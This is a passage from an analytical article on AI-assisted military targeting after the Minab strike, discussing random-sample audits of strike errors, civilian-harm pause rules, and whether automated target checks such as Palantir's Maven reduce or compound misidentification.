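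His argument fits the record in Somalia, where Airwars could not isolate Maven's effect. Post-strike review comes too late for the victims of the strike being reviewed, but it may protect people from later errors, and it gives trainers and developers real errors to work with.

The US military could estimate its error rate by investigating a random sample of its strikes in depth. Suppose it drew 300 targets at random from the 13,000 it struck in Iran, and investigators found that 6 had been misidentified in the records. The estimated error rate would be 2%, or 260 targets, with a plausible range from about 95 to 560. At 20 hours per target, the study would take 6,000 hours, or about a year's work for three people. Besides imagery, investigators would need local reports, public records and, where possible, witnesses.

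They would also need logs of what each person saw and approved. Bo suggests that blockchain records could make decisions easier to trace. A conventional log that users can't alter would probably do the same, provided someone outside the chain of command could read it.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, calls for a mandatory pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A complete halt could give an enemy time to recover, and commanders would resist any rule that an enemy could exploit with false reports of civilian harm. A narrower pause might cover only the process that failed. After Minab, the military could have suspended strikes on fixed sites with old records while staff rechecked the records, and still fired at launchers that posed an immediate threat.

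### Would more automation help?

In *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, the commentator benvanroo compares Minab to a car crash in which the self-driving system is blamed for a human mistake. On this view, human intelligence work failed, and more AI might have prevented the failure, because software can check every target against recent images and public maps without getting tired.

However, a second program may repeat the first one's error and make it seem more authoritative. Just Security describes how software could have "laundered" an old label into the strike plan, making it seem more certain than it was. Feldstein adds that a design flaw can have outsized effects when machines do so much of the work of combining intelligence.

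Both outcomes are possible, and a simple calculation shows how they differ. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 targets are civilian. Suppose also that careful staff catch 70% of the civilian ones, an automatic check catches 80%, and staff correctly resolve everything the check flags.

| Who checks | Civilian targets left |
|---|---|
| Careful staff alone | 6 |
| Automatic check, then careful staff | about 1 |
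| Automatic check, while staff stop looking for themselves | 4 |
| Automatic check that repeats the old label, while staff stop looking | 20 |

The third row is better than the first even though the staff have become complacent. Automation can therefore improve safety without perfect users, but only if it catches more errors than the staff used to. In the last row, the software catches none because it relies on the same record as the original label. A buyer who sees the software find one hidden school in a demonstration can't tell which of these cases applies.

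TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (November 2026) described the company's focus on civilian protection and linked it to the challenge Palantir faces in a divided Washington. After Minab, Palantir added functions that flag inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. These functions address the right failure, and the Pentagon could test how well they work by giving them several hundred records with known errors, then publishing the share they catch and the number of false alarms.

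Customers will largely decide how these functions affect a strike. The head of Palantir's UK business told the BBC that Maven is meant only as a guide, according to MyJoyOnline. Polly Scully, the company's UK defence lead, told Janes (2026) that a person remains in the loop but that the system is "adaptable to the requirement of the military". A customer could therefore make an unresolved warning block a strike or let users dismiss it with a click. Lewis says that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.
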